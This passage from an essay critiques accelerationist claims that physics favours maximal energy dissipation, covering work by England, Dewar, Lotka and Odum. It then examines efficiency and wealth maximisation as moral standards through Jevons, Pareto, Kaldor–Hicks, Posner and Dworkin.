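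Tyler acknowledges that organisms store energy as fat, which they would not do if they simply tended to produce entropy as fast as possible. He explains this as planning for future shortages. That may be right, but if burning energy and saving it both count as maximising entropy production, it is hard to say what behaviour would refute the theory. Tyler also uses "utility function" only to mean whatever a process maximises, and does not say that people ought to produce more entropy.

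In *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration*, Zhu and Zhu (2026) call growth and increasing complexity "innate, physical imperatives of the universe". They argue that open systems naturally evolve to maximise the flow and dissipation of energy. They conclude that nobody should halt the growth of artificial intelligence, because doing so would contradict the nature of life.

Most of their paper, however, is about the danger of too much dissipation. Burning fuel and splitting atoms add heat that Earth must radiate into space, and Zhu and Zhu assume a limit beyond which the planet's ecology would collapse. They want AI to offset its own heat by preventing waste elsewhere, for instance by routing cargo ships more efficiently, so that one joule of computing might save ten that people would otherwise waste. They also deplore war as "the ultimate entropy generator", though war would be one of the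 better ways to maximise dissipation if that were an imperative. Zhu and Zhu sensibly object that war destroys complexity, but this means they judge dissipation by what it produces.

### The minimum cost of a copy

The accelerationist argument relies on the work of the physicist Jeremy England. In *Statistical physics of self-replication* (2013), he set out to calculate the minimum heat something must give off when it copies itself.

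He started from a fact about very small events. The laws governing molecules work equally well forwards and backwards, so anything that can happen can in principle be undone. But if an event releases heat into its surroundings, the reverse event has to gather that heat up again, and this is less likely. The more heat the event releases, the more the odds favour the forward direction. England extended this relation to large-scale changes, such as one bacterium becoming two. Measuring entropy in units of Boltzmann's constant, the natural unit for counting molecular arrangements, he obtained:

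entropy produced ≥ ln (probability of the change ÷ probability of its reversal)

where ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose that a replicator makes copies of itself at a rate *g*, and that each new copy falls back into its original ingredients at a rate *δ*. In a short time d*t*, the probability of copying is *g* d*t* and the probability that the new copy reverts is *δ* d*t*. The d*t* cancels, leaving:

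entropy produced per replication ≥ ln(*g*/*δ*)

*Thermodynamics and the Origin of Life* (2022) points out that if the rates *g* and *δ* are equal, the population does not grow and the minimum entropy production is zero. Growth requires *g* to exceed *δ*, so every growing population must produce some entropy.

This is a minimum price. A train company that charges at least £10 for a journey has not promised that a passenger who pays £50 will arrive sooner. The minimum does not even rise with the speed of growth, because it depends only on the ratio of the rates:

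| Copies per hour, *g* | Reversions per hour, *δ* | Net growth per hour, *g* − *δ* | Minimum entropy, ln(*g*/*δ*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.69 |
| 20 | 10 | 10 | 0.69 |
| 20 | 1 | 19 | 3.00 |

The replicator in the second row grows ten times as fast as the one in the first but has the same minimum heat output, because it falls apart ten times as readily. England noted that a simpler or less durable replicator needs to give off less heat to grow. He gave the example of an RNA molecule that doubles in an hour and whose bonds last about four years. It must give off at least 7 kilocalories per mole, and the reaction that builds it supplies about 10. DNA lasts far longer, so copying it in the same way would require at least 16, more than the reaction can supply. Fragility may therefore have helped RNA to replicate before DNA did.

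England also estimated that the gut bacterium *E. coli* gives off less than six times the minimum heat when it divides. He found this remarkably efficient for such a versatile organism, and added that thermodynamics alone might allow it to grow much faster without giving off more heat. These passages could lead a reader to admire efficiency as easily as high energy use.

One of his conclusions does sound more like accelerationism. If two replicators are equally durable and organised, the one that gives off more heat has a higher *maximum* growth rate. But giving off more heat does not ensure that a replicator reaches that maximum, just as a boiler that loses more heat through poor insulation does not warm the house any faster.

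The formula's most important limitation is that it compares a change only with its own reversal. Producing a lot of entropy can therefore make a change practically irreversible without making it likely to happen. Burning a litre of petrol produces so much entropy that nobody will ever see the fumes turn back into petrol, but without a spark, petrol can sit in a sealed can for years.

In *Biology and Nonequilibrium* (2015), the mathematical physicist David Ruelle rederived England's general relation between irreversibility and entropy in a different way. In *Thermodynamic dissipation does not bound replicator growth and decay rates* (2024), Kolchinsky accepted England's general approach but argued that his formula for replicators does not constrain how fast real organisms grow and die.

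Kolchinsky first extended the formula to a population of *n* replicators, which gives a minimum of ln(*g*/*δ*) + ln *n* for each new one. This minimum rises without limit as *n* grows, yet making one more bacterium doesn't require unlimited entropy, so the assumptions must be inconsistent. A molecule that helps assemble copies of itself from certain ingredients must also help take copies apart into those ingredients. The more copies there are, the more often they dismantle one another, so the rate of reversion per copy cannot stay fixed.

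Real organisms seldom revert to their ingredients. A dead bacterium decays into waste, while a true reversal would require it to turn carbon dioxide back into sugar and oxygen. England assumed that decay into waste was faster and used it to estimate the rate of reversion. But Kolchinsky points out that, when one by-product of copying is plentiful, RNA can revert in about a minute per nucleotide, compared with the four years that England used. If we put the actual death rate of *E. coli* into the formula, the minimum is 7.6 units of entropy. England estimates that the bacterium produces about 330 billion, so the inequality is true in this case but barely constrains bacteria.

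### Dissipative adaptation

A law that favoured dissipation would have to compare possible futures. England proposed something closer to such a law in later work. *Statistical Physics of Adaptation* (2014), which he wrote with two colleagues, argues that matter under an external drive *can* tend towards organised states that form through increased dissipation. In *Dissipative adaptation in driven self-assembly* (2015), England proposed a general mechanism that "may be applicable" to many such systems.

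A tray of loosely connected parts that somebody keeps shaking shows how this works. Moving from one arrangement to another often takes a push, like rolling a ball over a hump. When the shaking supplies the push and the parts then lose that energy as heat, they no longer have enough energy to go back, so the change tends to last. Arrangements that absorb energy well from this kind of shaking undergo more of these changes. Over time the parts may settle into a structure that looks adapted to the shaking, because it formed by absorbing and dissipating a lot of work.

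The theory compares the odds of two outcomes that start from the same point. Those odds depend on dissipation, on how much energy each outcome stores, and on how easily the system can move between its starting point and each outcome. If the other two influences were equal, an outcome reached through more reliable dissipation would be more likely. But they rarely are equal, and nobody knows how to calculate them for anything as complicated as a cell. Mercury takes in about as much sunlight as Earth, because it is smaller but much nearer the sun. As far as anyone knows, it has never had any life, apparently because there was no route from rock to bacteria.

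England's 2015 paper contains several warnings that his popularisers tend to omit. The averages in the theory can depend heavily on rare histories in which a system dissipates far less than usual. A system that has dissipated a lot of energy in the past will not necessarily go on doing so. For example, a singer's note may make a glass vibrate strongly, but the most likely result may be a pile of shards that hardly absorb the note. England therefore denied that rates of dissipation must always rise. Close to equilibrium, his account is consistent with the chemist Ilya Prigogine's earlier result that a system settles into the state that produces the *least* entropy its surroundings allow.

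Later studies have confirmed that this kind of adaptation can happen. In 2017 Jordan Horowitz and England simulated random networks of chemical reactions in which only unusual mixtures could draw strongly on an energy source. The networks moved towards mixtures finely tuned to that source more often than chance would predict. In 2018 chemists placed a bacterial protein inside droplets with chemical fuel, where the protein formed fibrils that grew and then divided in two. The fibrils looked lifelike, but they carried no genes and could not evolve.

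Other results give less support to the idea that matter has a general tendency to dissipate energy. *Emergence of energy-avoiding and energy-seeking behaviours in nonequilibrium dissipative quantum systems* (2022) reports that simple models can show either behaviour. In 2021 Pavel Chvykov, England and colleagues experimented with small robots that flapped their arms and pushed one another. The robots tended to spend their time in orderly arrangements where the flapping jostled them least. This is good evidence that driven matter can organise itself, but low jostling was the measure that predicted the order.

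*Low-dissipation self-assembly protocols of active sticky particles* (2022) searched for ways to build a structure while producing as little entropy as possible. It simulated 750 sticky particles that could propel themselves, and aimed to gather at least 70 per cent of them into a solid. Letting the particles drift and stick produced the least entropy when there was plenty of time, but they had to swim when time was short, which produced more. The extra dissipation made assembly faster but wasn't needed to form the required amount of solid. *Steering Active-Colloid Assembly by Biasing Dissipation* (2026) uses dissipation to guide self-propelled particles into a target structure. It notes that, unless somebody controls the dissipation, such systems still tend to form random components that are not adapted to their environment.

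The theory describes systems that receive energy from outside and give off heat to their surroundings. The universe as a whole has no known outside source of energy, so a claim about what "the universe" favours goes beyond the theory. The claim would also be awkward for accelerationists, because a universe that favoured entropy above all would favour matter collapsing into black holes over the building of cities. Astronomers estimate that supermassive black holes contain vastly more entropy than all the stars together.

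England hasn't treated his physics as a guide to how to live, either. In his 2013 paper he remarked that an observer can see self-replication only after deciding what counts as the "self". The observer could group the same atoms in many other ways, and nothing in the physics singles out bacteria as the things that matter. In 2017 a character in Dan Brown's novel *Origin* used England's theory to argue against God. England, a religious Jew, replied in the *Wall Street Journal* that physics is useful for talking about the world but can't address everything that needs saying about human life. He was defending religion, several years before effective accelerationism began, but his reply also applies to anyone who hopes to derive a morality from his equations.

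### Do systems maximise entropy production?

Tyler's argument, and part of Zhu and Zhu's, depends on a different proposal, the principle of maximum entropy production. According to this principle, a system away from equilibrium develops in a way that produces entropy as fast as its circumstances allow. *Relaxed plasma equilibria and entropy-related plasma self-organization principles* (2008) traces environmental scientists' interest in the principle to Garth Paltridge, who applied it to Earth's climate in the 1970s.

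Suppose the tropics would be 40 degrees warmer than the poles if no heat flowed between them, and each unit of heat flow narrows the gap by one degree. The entropy produced is roughly proportional to the flow multiplied by the remaining gap. With a flow of 10, the product is 10 × 30, or 300. It rises to 400 at a flow of 20, falls back to 300 at 30, and reaches zero at 40, when the temperatures are equal. The principle therefore predicts a flow of 20, which produces the most entropy. Paltridge obtained a fairly realistic climate from a more detailed version of this reasoning, which is impressive because he did not have to model the winds.

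The example also shows that maximizing entropy production is different from maximizing energy flow. In this simple case, entropy production is highest when the flow is half its largest possible value, so the maximum entropy production principle doesn't support moving as much energy as possible.

A successful prediction about climate would not make the principle a law. Roderick Dewar tried to give it a general foundation in 2003, in *Information theory explanation of the fluctuation theorem*, and again in 2005. He used the physicist Edwin Jaynes's method for making predictions from incomplete information. The method is to choose the description that fits the known facts and assumes the least about everything else. Dewar applied it to the possible histories of a system and concluded that the most probable behaviour would maximise entropy production.

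Bruers (2007), in *A discussion on maximum entropy production and information theory*, checked the derivations against a simple mathematical model. Near equilibrium, the 2003 version led to minimum entropy production rather than the maximum Dewar wanted. The main argument of the 2005 version worked only for systems close enough to equilibrium that flows increase in proportion to the forces behind them, and living things are usually much further away. Bruers also found unresolved problems in another derivation, given in an appendix. *Comment on an information theoretic approach* (2010) goes further, arguing that the analysis underlying both papers has a fundamental problem.

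In 2009 Dewar presented the principle more modestly, as a method of inference that turns physical assumptions into predictions. If a prediction fails, the scientist should look for a mistaken or missing assumption. This method is useful, and it may explain why the principle works for some problems. But a method that always allows us to blame the assumptions doesn't show that nature has the goal of maximising anything. Tyler treats Dewar's derivation as an explanation of why irreversible systems of all kinds move rapidly towards high entropy, but the derivation establishes much less than that.

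### What survives

Accelerationists are right that life depends on free energy, that irreversible changes such as growth produce entropy, and that matter supplied with energy can sometimes organise itself. These are substantial discoveries, and they show that order can arise without violating the second law. But physicists have not found a law that makes the most dissipative future the most probable, and some driven systems settle into states that absorb very little energy. Jeremy England's work on molecules also does not extend to markets.

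A defender could appeal to history instead of thermodynamics. Humanity uses far more energy than it did two centuries ago, and demand for computing may well push the total higher. This is a reasonable basis for a forecast, but the forecast then depends on fuel prices, birth rates, inventions and elections, some of which people can change. The laws of physics also allow energy use to fall. Britain uses considerably less energy per head than it did in the early 1970s, partly because its machines are more efficient and partly because it imports goods it used to make.

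## Efficient at what, and can efficiency and energy use be maximised together?

More efficient machines helped to lower Britain's energy use, but a machine's efficiency depends on what someone wants from it. An old-fashioned 100-watt light bulb gives out a few watts of light and the rest as heat, so as a lamp it is only a few per cent efficient. If a farmer uses it to keep chicks warm, nearly all of its output is useful to her, and it is close to 100 per cent efficient.

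Alexander (2009) notes that engineers use "efficiency" for a ratio of yield to resources, while in ordinary speech the word "generally denotes approval". This makes it easy to forget that somebody has to choose what counts as the yield. If the yield is stolen jewellery, a burglar who steals more per hour is more efficient, but this doesn't benefit his victims.

One physical measure of efficiency, the share of free energy that survives a process, may seem to depend on nobody's wishes. An electric heater turns all its electricity into heat, so in terms of energy it is 100 per cent efficient. But if the room is at 20 °C and the air outside is at 0 °C, even a perfect engine could turn only about 7 per cent of that heat back into work (the 20-degree difference divided by the room's absolute temperature, 293 K). The heater has destroyed the other 93 per cent of the free energy. A heat pump uses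 electricity to bring in heat from the cold air outside. If it delivers three units of heat for each unit of electricity, it keeps three times as much free energy as the heater, or about 20 per cent. A perfect heat pump would keep all of it and deliver nearly 15 units of heat for each unit of electricity.

These lower figures are useful because the heater's 100 per cent doesn't show that a third of the electricity would warm the room just as well. But we still have to specify an output. If all that mattered were the share of free energy left at the end, an unused battery would score higher than any appliance in use. Comparing the heater with the heat pump is meaningful only because people want the room at 20 °C. Speed matters too, because they want it warm by this evening. Roach, Salamon and colleagues (2018), in *Application of Finite-Time and Control Thermodynamics to Biological Processes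 at Multiple Scales*, define waste heat as the heat a process gives off beyond the minimum needed to run at a specified rate.

### Health per dollar

Some outputs matter a great deal morally. Ord (2013), in *The Moral Imperative toward Cost-Effectiveness in Global Health*, compares two ways to spend $40,000 on fighting blindness. By his figures, the money could pay for one guide dog in the United States, or for operations in Africa that would cure more than 2,000 people of trachoma, an eye infection, at less than $20 each. This probably overstates the benefit of trachoma surgery, which mostly prevents further damage and seldom restores lost sight. But even if surgery saved the sight of only a tenth as many people, it would be a far better use of the money.

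Ord compares illnesses using the disability-adjusted life-year, or DALY, which adds the years of life lost to the years lived with a disability multiplied by a severity weight. A person who is deaf for ten years and then dies five years early loses 5 + (10 × 0.333), or 8.33 DALYs. Among 108 health programmes in developing countries, the estimated gain per $1,000 ranged from 0.02 DALYs to 300, with a median of 5. Moving money from the median programme to the best would do 60 times as much good. The estimates are rough, but even if the best programme were ten times worse than estimated and the worst ten times better, the best would still achieve 150 times as much as the worst.

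A health minister who ignores such differences lets people die whom the same budget could have saved. This is a serious wrong, so there can be a duty not to waste resources. But the duty comes from the patients' health. If one clinic filled in 15,000 times as many forms per dollar as another, the minister would have no duty to move money to it.

Ord distinguishes his method from cost-benefit analysis, which, like wealth maximisation, values a treatment by what people would pay for it. He also notes that his method takes the budget as given and doesn't settle whether the results are worth the money. He thinks supporters of every plausible ethical theory should accept that funding the most cost-effective programmes is important, because there is no serious objection to saving many people instead of a few.

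That seems right when the differences are so large, but it leaves some hard cases. The programme that came last was surgery for Kaposi's sarcoma, a cancer associated with AIDS. A patient with this cancer could fairly ask whether she has any claim on the health service. And if officials count a year lived with deafness as two-thirds of a healthy year, saving a deaf person's life may count as a smaller gain than saving a hearing person's. Whoever chooses the measure of health has to make moral judgments before calculating any ratio.

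### Speed costs free energy

Even when the output is simply useful energy, a machine that delivers it fastest is usually not running at its most efficient. Suppose a 10-volt battery has an internal resistance of 1 ohm and stores 90 kilojoules, and its voltage stays constant until it is empty. The current is the voltage divided by the total resistance, so a 9-ohm appliance draws 1 amp. The battery then gives up 10 watts, of which 9 reach the appliance and 1 heats the battery. Other appliances give different results:

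| Appliance | Power drawn | Power delivered | Efficiency | Useful energy before the battery is empty | Time until empty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 ohms | 10 W | 9 W | 90% | 81 kJ | 2.5 hours |
| 1 ohm | 50 W | 25 W | 50% | 45 kJ | 30 minutes |
| None (short circuit) | 100 W | 0 W | 0% | 0 kJ | 15 minutes |

The 1-ohm appliance receives the most power that this battery can deliver, but half the energy goes to waste. Someone who wanted to draw as much energy as possible would join the terminals with a thick wire, which would draw 100 watts and only heat the battery. Anyone proposing an energy-maximising standard therefore needs to specify whether to count the energy drawn or the energy delivered to something useful.

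Heat engines involve a similar trade-off, between efficiency and power. If a furnace is at 600 K and the surroundings are at 300 K, no engine can turn more than 1 − 300/600, or 50 per cent, of the furnace's heat into work. To reach this Carnot limit, the gas in the engine would have to be at 600 K while it took in heat. But heat doesn't flow between things at the same temperature, so the engine would run infinitely slowly and its power would be zero. To run at a practical speed, the gas must be cooler than the furnace when it takes in heat and warmer than the surroundings when it gives heat off. This narrower temperature range lowers the efficiency. In 1975 the physicists F. L. Curzon and B. Ahlborn calculated that, in a simple model, power is greatest at an efficiency of 1 − √(300/600), or about 29 per cent. If heat enters and leaves the engine equally easily, the gas is then at about 512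 K when it takes in heat and 362 K when it gives heat off.

Physics Today (1984) calls this "the cost of speed". Ostwald had already recognised it when he argued that each task has a best pace. A power company would normally run its engines between maximum efficiency and maximum power, at a point that depends on fuel and electricity prices.

A better design can sometimes improve both power and efficiency, but once a machine is built, its operator has to choose between them. James Joule and others once took the result for the 1-ohm appliance to mean that no battery-driven motor could be more than 50 per cent efficient. In 1880 Thomas Edison, or his colleague Francis Upton, realised that engineers could lower the resistance of the source. If the battery's internal resistance were 0.1 ohm, the 9-ohm appliance would receive 10.9 watts at 99 per cent efficiency.

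### The maximum power principle

Some ecologists think natural selection settles this choice for living things. Lotka (1922), in *Contribution to the Energetics of Evolution*, started from Boltzmann's remark that organisms compete above all for available energy. *What did Lotka really say?* confirms that he meant free energy. An organism that captures more of it and directs it into survival and reproduction will tend to leave more descendants. If some free energy is unused, a species that can use it will grow without taking anything from its rivals, so the total flow of energy through living things will rise.

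Lotka gave the example of American farmland, which then fed about 105 million people. If crops grew twice as fast and farmers took two harvests a year, the land could support twice as many people without more plants in the fields at any one time. He concluded that natural selection tends to make the flow of energy as large as the constraints on the system allow. Although Ostwald disliked waste, he had proposed a similar-sounding principle, that nature carries out whichever transformation converts the most energy in a given time. Lotka thought Ostwald's principle did not apply generally.

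He was cautious about his own principle too. Selection can work only on the variants that arise, so he considered it only probable that evolution would move towards the greatest energy flow. Where energy was scarce, he expected the most economical organism to win. Bettencourt is much more confident, writing in *Maximum Power as a Physical Principle of Evolution* that the idea "must be true because it follows from the laws of physics". But the argument also requires suitable variants to arise and pass on their advantages, which the laws of physics do not guarantee.

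In 1955 the ecologist Howard Odum and the chemical engineer Richard Pinkerton combined this idea with reasoning like that for the battery. An organism running at its highest efficiency would be too slow to compete, while one running as fast as possible would turn nearly all its energy into heat. Odum and Pinkerton proposed that the survivors would run at the intermediate efficiency that gives the most useful power, which is 50 per cent in the simplest cases. They also applied this maximum power principle to human economies (Hall and McWhirter, 2023, *Maximum power in evolution, ecology and economics*).

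Odum also drew moral conclusions from it, offering ten commandments of an "energy ethic" in *Environment, Power, and Society* (1971). He told readers not to waste potential energy, to judge value by energy instead of money, and to judge what is right by its part in the survival of their system. But he also told them not to cultivate high power unnecessarily, because it causes destruction and noise, so even Odum did not think people should always use as much energy as they could. He treated energy as important because systems need it to survive, but some systems, such as a well-run slave plantation, do not deserve to survive.

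The evidence that the principle describes nature is mixed. In 2008 the biologist John DeLong reanalysed published experiments in which two species competed and found that the principle predicted the winners well. Post Carbon Institute's *Evolution and Climate Change Through the Lens of Power* (2021) quotes his explanation that an organism with more power has more opportunity to put energy into survival and reproduction.

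Ju and DeAngelis (2008), in *The R\*, rule and energy flux in a plant-nutrient ecosystem*, describe a rival rule, under which the species that can survive on the lowest level of a scarce resource wins. They report impressive support for it, nearly all from studies of microbes and other plankton, and add that in simple models it predicts the outcome better than energy intake does. The two rules may often predict the same winner, since a species that can live on less may build up a larger population and so use more energy in total. An experiment that supports one rule therefore doesn't necessarily count against the other.

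Månsson and McGlade, in *Ecology, thermodynamics and H.T. Odum's conjectures*, conclude that observations and models contradict the maximum power principle on many scales. Gianinetti (2026), in *A Reappraisal of the Principle of Maximum Power*, defends a version of it but admits that its simplest form is a truism. If two microbes share a dish, the one that turns food into growth faster will grow faster, other things being equal. In a more realistic version, the winner must also cope with predators and competitors, which makes the principle hard to test because researchers often can't identify and compare all the possible competitors in advance.

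Gianinetti also finds the "useful" output of a living thing hard to define and settles on biomass, roughly the amount of living material, as a measure of success. Forests do well by this measure because they store energy in wood for a long time, although this slows the rate at which they dissipate it. He argues that humans have increased their own power by reducing the power of the rest of the biosphere. Anyone who wants to maximise power therefore has to decide whether to count only human power or that of every living thing.

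The best strategy may also change over time. Roach and colleagues find that living systems generally favour power early in their development and efficiency later. *Linking power, efficiency, and bifurcations in consumer–resource systems* proves that, in a standard model of a species and its food supply, the species' output power is greatest exactly at the point where steady populations give way to cycles of boom and crash. A fishery manager would have good reason to avoid operating near that point.

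Even supporters of such principles disagree about whether power is what nature maximises. In a lecture, Hall and McWhirter list about a dozen quantities that researchers have proposed nature maximises or minimises, including efficiency, entropy production, biomass, diversity and profit. Anyone who wanted to copy nature would first have to choose one of them.

### When efficiency raises energy use

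Higher efficiency sometimes increases a whole economy's energy use. In *The Coal Question* (1865), the economist William Stanley Jevons observed that Scottish ironmakers had cut their coal use per ton of iron by more than two-thirds. Yet between 1830 and 1863 their total coal use rose tenfold, so they must have been making over thirty times as much iron. Efficiency made iron cheaper, which encouraged people to buy more, though it was probably not the only cause, since Britain was also building railways.

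Economists call this response the *rebound effect* and measure it as the share of the expected energy saving that people lose by using more energy. Suppose a driver who burns 1,000 litres of petrol a year buys a car that needs half as much per kilometre. She expects to save 500 litres. If cheaper driving leads her to travel 20 per cent further, she burns 600 litres and saves only 400, so the rebound is 20 per cent. If she also spends the money she saves on a flight, the rebound is larger. Total energy use rises only if the rebound exceeds 100 per cent. She would have to drive more than twice as far as before for driving alone to cause that.

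Studies of heating and driving often find that households lose about 10 to 30 per cent of the energy savings expected from greater efficiency because they heat or drive more, which is called the rebound effect. Estimates for whole economies are higher, but much less certain because nobody can observe how much energy a country would have used without its efficiency gains. Paul Brockway and colleagues reviewed the evidence in 2021 and concluded that the economy-wide rebound may cancel more than half of the expected savings. In the same year, Stephan Bruns, Alessio Moneta and David Stern estimated a rebound of around 100 per cent in the United States after four years, which would mean that efficiency gains left energy use roughly unchanged.

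A rebound can be beneficial. A pensioner who insulates her flat may then heat her bedroom for the first time. She saves less gas than predicted, but she is no longer cold at night. Whether the extra heating is waste depends on how much her comfort matters. A strict energy-maximiser, who counts saved energy as a loss until somebody uses it, could welcome the insulation only if the rebound exceeded 100 per cent, so that total energy use rose.

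### Making a supply last

A defender of the energy standards could try to combine them by maximising the total useful energy that people obtain over time. The best way to do this would depend on the source. A battery or a coal seam holds a fixed amount of energy, so using it slowly and efficiently yields more useful energy. Sunlight, like Vidal's wasted starlight, is lost if it isn't captured when it arrives, so the owner of a solar panel obtains the most by running it at maximum power.

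With a fixed stock, however, efficiency alone gives no reason to stop slowing down. Connected to a 99-ohm appliance, the battery would deliver 89 kilojoules, more than in any row of the table, but it would take 25 hours at just under 1 watt. That would be useless to someone who needed 9 watts tonight.

Suppose the battery has to run a pump that keeps a patient breathing until an ambulance arrives. If the pump needs 25 watts and the ambulance is twenty minutes away, a nurse should choose the setting that wastes half the energy. If the pump needs only 9 watts and the ambulance is two hours away, she should choose the setting that wastes a tenth. A defender who ignores the patient has to choose between drawing as much energy as possible, which would mean the short circuit, and wasting as little as possible, which would mean leaving the battery in its drawer. Letting the patient's needs decide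 avoids both results, but the defender is then treating energy as a means of keeping the patient alive.

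## Can economic efficiency serve as a moral standard?

Efficiency is always measured against a chosen output. A nurse with one patient and one battery can see what the energy is for, but a government has to choose among millions of people who want different things from the same land, steel and electricity. Economists choose the satisfaction of each person's preferences as the output, which seems to favour nobody. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Philosophy*, analysts who assess legal rules usually judge them by Pareto efficiency or by some measure of social welfare.

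### Gains with and without losers

A change is a *Pareto improvement*, after the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto, if it makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. An arrangement is *Pareto efficient* if nobody can gain unless somebody else loses.

Most real policies have losers. When Britain repealed its Corn Laws in 1846, cheaper grain helped people who bought bread and hurt landowners who sold wheat. In 1939 the economist Nicholas Kaldor used this example to propose a weaker test, which John Hicks developed in the same year. A change is a *Kaldor–Hicks improvement* if the winners gain enough that they could fully compensate the losers and still come out ahead, whether or not they pay anything. Suppose Ann and Bob have £50 each, and their council is considering three schemes:

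| | Ann | Bob | Total | Pareto improvement? | Kaldor–Hicks improvement? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | £50 | £50 | £100 | | |
| Scheme 1 | £60 | £50 | £110 | Yes | Yes |
| Scheme 2 | £90 | £40 | £130 | No | Yes |
| Scheme 3 | £130 | £0 | £130 | No | Yes |

Under the second scheme, Ann could give Bob £10 and still gain £30, which would make the scheme and the payment together a Pareto improvement. But if she doesn't pay him, Bob is £10 poorer, and the fact that she could have paid does little to make up for his loss. The third scheme produces the same total wealth as the second but leaves Bob with nothing.

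Pareto efficiency is compatible with extreme inequality because any transfer from a rich person makes that person worse off. In 1970 the economist Amartya Sen remarked that an economy could be optimal in Pareto's sense and still "perfectly disgusting". If Ann and Bob have £100 to divide and each cares only about their own share, every division that uses all the money is efficient, including £100 for Ann and nothing for Bob. A division that gives them £49 each and wastes £2 is inefficient. Yet moving from that division to the one that leaves Bob with nothing would not be a Pareto improvement, so even by Pareto's test an efficient arrangement is not always better than an inefficient one.

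Kaldor thought that economists could recommend repealing the Corn Laws and leave politicians to decide whether to compensate the landowners. Hicks later suggested that if a country applied the test to many decisions, the gains and losses would even out and almost everyone would be better off in the end. That may happen if the losses fall roughly at random. It is less likely if the test measures gains by what people would pay, since the same poor people can lose every time.

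### Posner's case for wealth

The American legal scholar Richard Posner turned this kind of test into a moral theory. Critics had treated the economic analysis of law as a branch of utilitarianism, which judges acts by the happiness they produce. Posner (1979), in *Utilitarianism, Economics and Legal Theory*, replied that the two were different and that wealth maximisation was the firmer basis for law. He defined wealth as the total value of everything in a society, with each thing valued at what its owner would sell it for or what someone else would pay for it. Under this definition, a preference counts only if it is backed by money.

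Posner thought this requirement restrained people's wants. He complained that if one man enjoys pulling the wings off flies more than another enjoys feeding pigeons, a consistent utilitarian has to consider the first the better man. Under wealth maximisation, a sadist would have to buy his victims' consent, which would soon use up the wealth of all but the richest sadists. Posner also described a poor man who steals a $10,000 necklace for his wife. The theft might increase happiness if the couple enjoy the necklace more than its owner did. But the thief could not have paid $10,000 for it, so by Posner's measure the necklace was worth more to the owner and the theft reduced wealth.

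Posner's argument centred on the difference between having a capacity for pleasure and doing productive work that benefits others. A carpenter who sells a table for £500 to someone who would have paid £700 makes the buyer £200 better off, and he can't grow rich in this way without benefiting other people. Posner added that an economy that works this way rewards honesty, hard work and keeping promises. But an heir who has never done productive work can bid with inherited money, and her £500 counts for as much as the carpenter's.

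Posner accepted that people with no money and nothing to sell would not count unless someone with money cared about them, though he admitted that this grated on modern sensibilities. His textbook *Economic Analysis of Law* gives probably the clearest example. A poor family's child will be a dwarf without a scarce and expensive growth hormone, but the parents could not afford it even if they borrowed against everything the child might later earn. A rich family buys the hormone to make a child of normal height a few inches taller. By Posner's measure, the hormone is worth more to the rich family, though it would bring more happiness to the poor one.

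Posner acknowledged that the example showed the limits of efficiency as an ethical criterion. The case is awkward for a theory he thought improved on utilitarianism, because here a utilitarian reaches the verdict most people would accept. Efficiency favors one child only because that child's parents have more money. If the two families swapped fortunes, the hormone would count as more valuable to the other child, although neither child's body had changed.

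### Derek's book

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin denied that an increase in wealth is in itself an improvement. In the main example of *Is Wealth a Value?* (Dworkin 1980), Derek owns a book that he would sell for $2 and Amartya would pay $3 for it. A tyrant takes the book from Derek and gives it to Amartya without compensating Derek. The seizure costs less than the two men would have spent haggling, so wealth rises by about a dollar. Dworkin thought this did not make the society better in any respect.

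Dworkin then changed the details, because a reader might think the transfer improved something if Amartya seems to want the book more. Derek is now poor and ill, the book is one of his few comforts, and he would sell it for $2 only because he needs medicine. Amartya is rich and would pay $3 for it on the slight chance that he will read it one day. The transfer still adds a dollar of wealth, although it makes Derek more miserable and gives Amartya almost nothing.

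Posner's theory provides a partial reply. He wanted the law to imitate a market only where the costs of bargaining prevent a real one from working, as they do between a driver and the stranger he is about to hit. Two men can usually bargain over a book, so the law should protect Derek's ownership and leave Amartya to make an offer. But Dworkin stipulated that haggling would cost more than force. In that case, protecting Derek's ownership loses a little wealth, and a strict wealth-maximiser can object to the seizure only on the basis of its wider effects, such as the fear that tyrants cause. Those effects are real, but Derek objects because the book was his.

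The example counts most heavily against wealth as a ground of value. If wealth were good in itself, even slightly, then something good would have happened when the book changed hands, whatever else was wrong with the transfer. Someone who regards wealth only as a proxy for welfare can agree with Dworkin.

### Who owns what before the bidding starts

Posner claimed that wealth maximisation could support rights as well as guide how they are traded. Exchange requires owners, so he recommended exclusive rights over everything scarce and valuable. Because bargaining is costly, the law should initially give each right to whoever is likely to value it most. If the law gave a stranger the right to a worker's labour, the worker would generally buy it back, so giving it to the worker initially avoids that transaction.

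Dworkin objected in the 1970s that the economic theory of law needs a prior theory of who owns what. What people can pay depends on what they own, so nobody can measure willingness to pay until somebody has assigned rights. Using willingness to pay to assign those rights is therefore circular.

Posner discussed slavery as a case where this circularity matters a great deal. If A begins as B's slave, A may be unable to buy his freedom, since B owns his labour, the only thing of value he might have had. If A begins free, B may be unwilling to pay what A would demand to give up his freedom. In both cases, whoever starts with the right keeps it, and the result is efficient. Posner replied that this happens only when a right makes up a large part of someone's wealth, and that at worst it narrows the theory's scope. He also insisted that the theory could be used to assign the starting rights.

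The theory can presumably justify freedom by saying that free workers produce more, as Posner thought they generally do. But then the case against slavery depends on whether they actually did. In 1974 the economic historians Robert Fogel and Stanley Engerman argued that slave plantations in the American South had been about a third more efficient than farms in the free North. Other historians disputed their figures, which may well have been mistaken, but nobody should have to wait for that dispute to be settled to know whether slavery was wrong.

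Ownership can also affect the value of small things. In experiments published in 1990, Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler gave coffee mugs to some participants. In one experiment, the typical owner wanted about $7 to sell a mug, while the typical non-owner would pay about $3. A mug is a trivial part of anyone's wealth, so Posner's reply does not cover this case. However, later studies have found smaller gaps among experienced traders, and the problem is much more serious for a person's labour than for a mug.

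The Kaldor–Hicks test can even approve a change and its reversal. The economist Tibor Scitovsky pointed this out in 1941. Suppose that a village can graze a field or plough it, and that both villagers would rather have one loaf and one cheese than two of either:

| | Alice has | Ben has |
|---|---|---|
| Field ploughed | 2 loaves | 1 cheese |
| Field grazed | 1 loaf | 2 cheeses |

If the village switches from ploughing to grazing, Ben gains a cheese and Alice loses a loaf. Ben could give Alice his extra cheese. She would then have a loaf and a cheese, which she prefers to two loaves, and he would be no worse off than before, so the switch passes the test. If the village then switches back, Alice gains a loaf and Ben loses a cheese, but she could give him the extra loaf. He would have one of each, which he prefers to two cheeses, and she would be no worse off than under grazing, so the switch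 back passes too.

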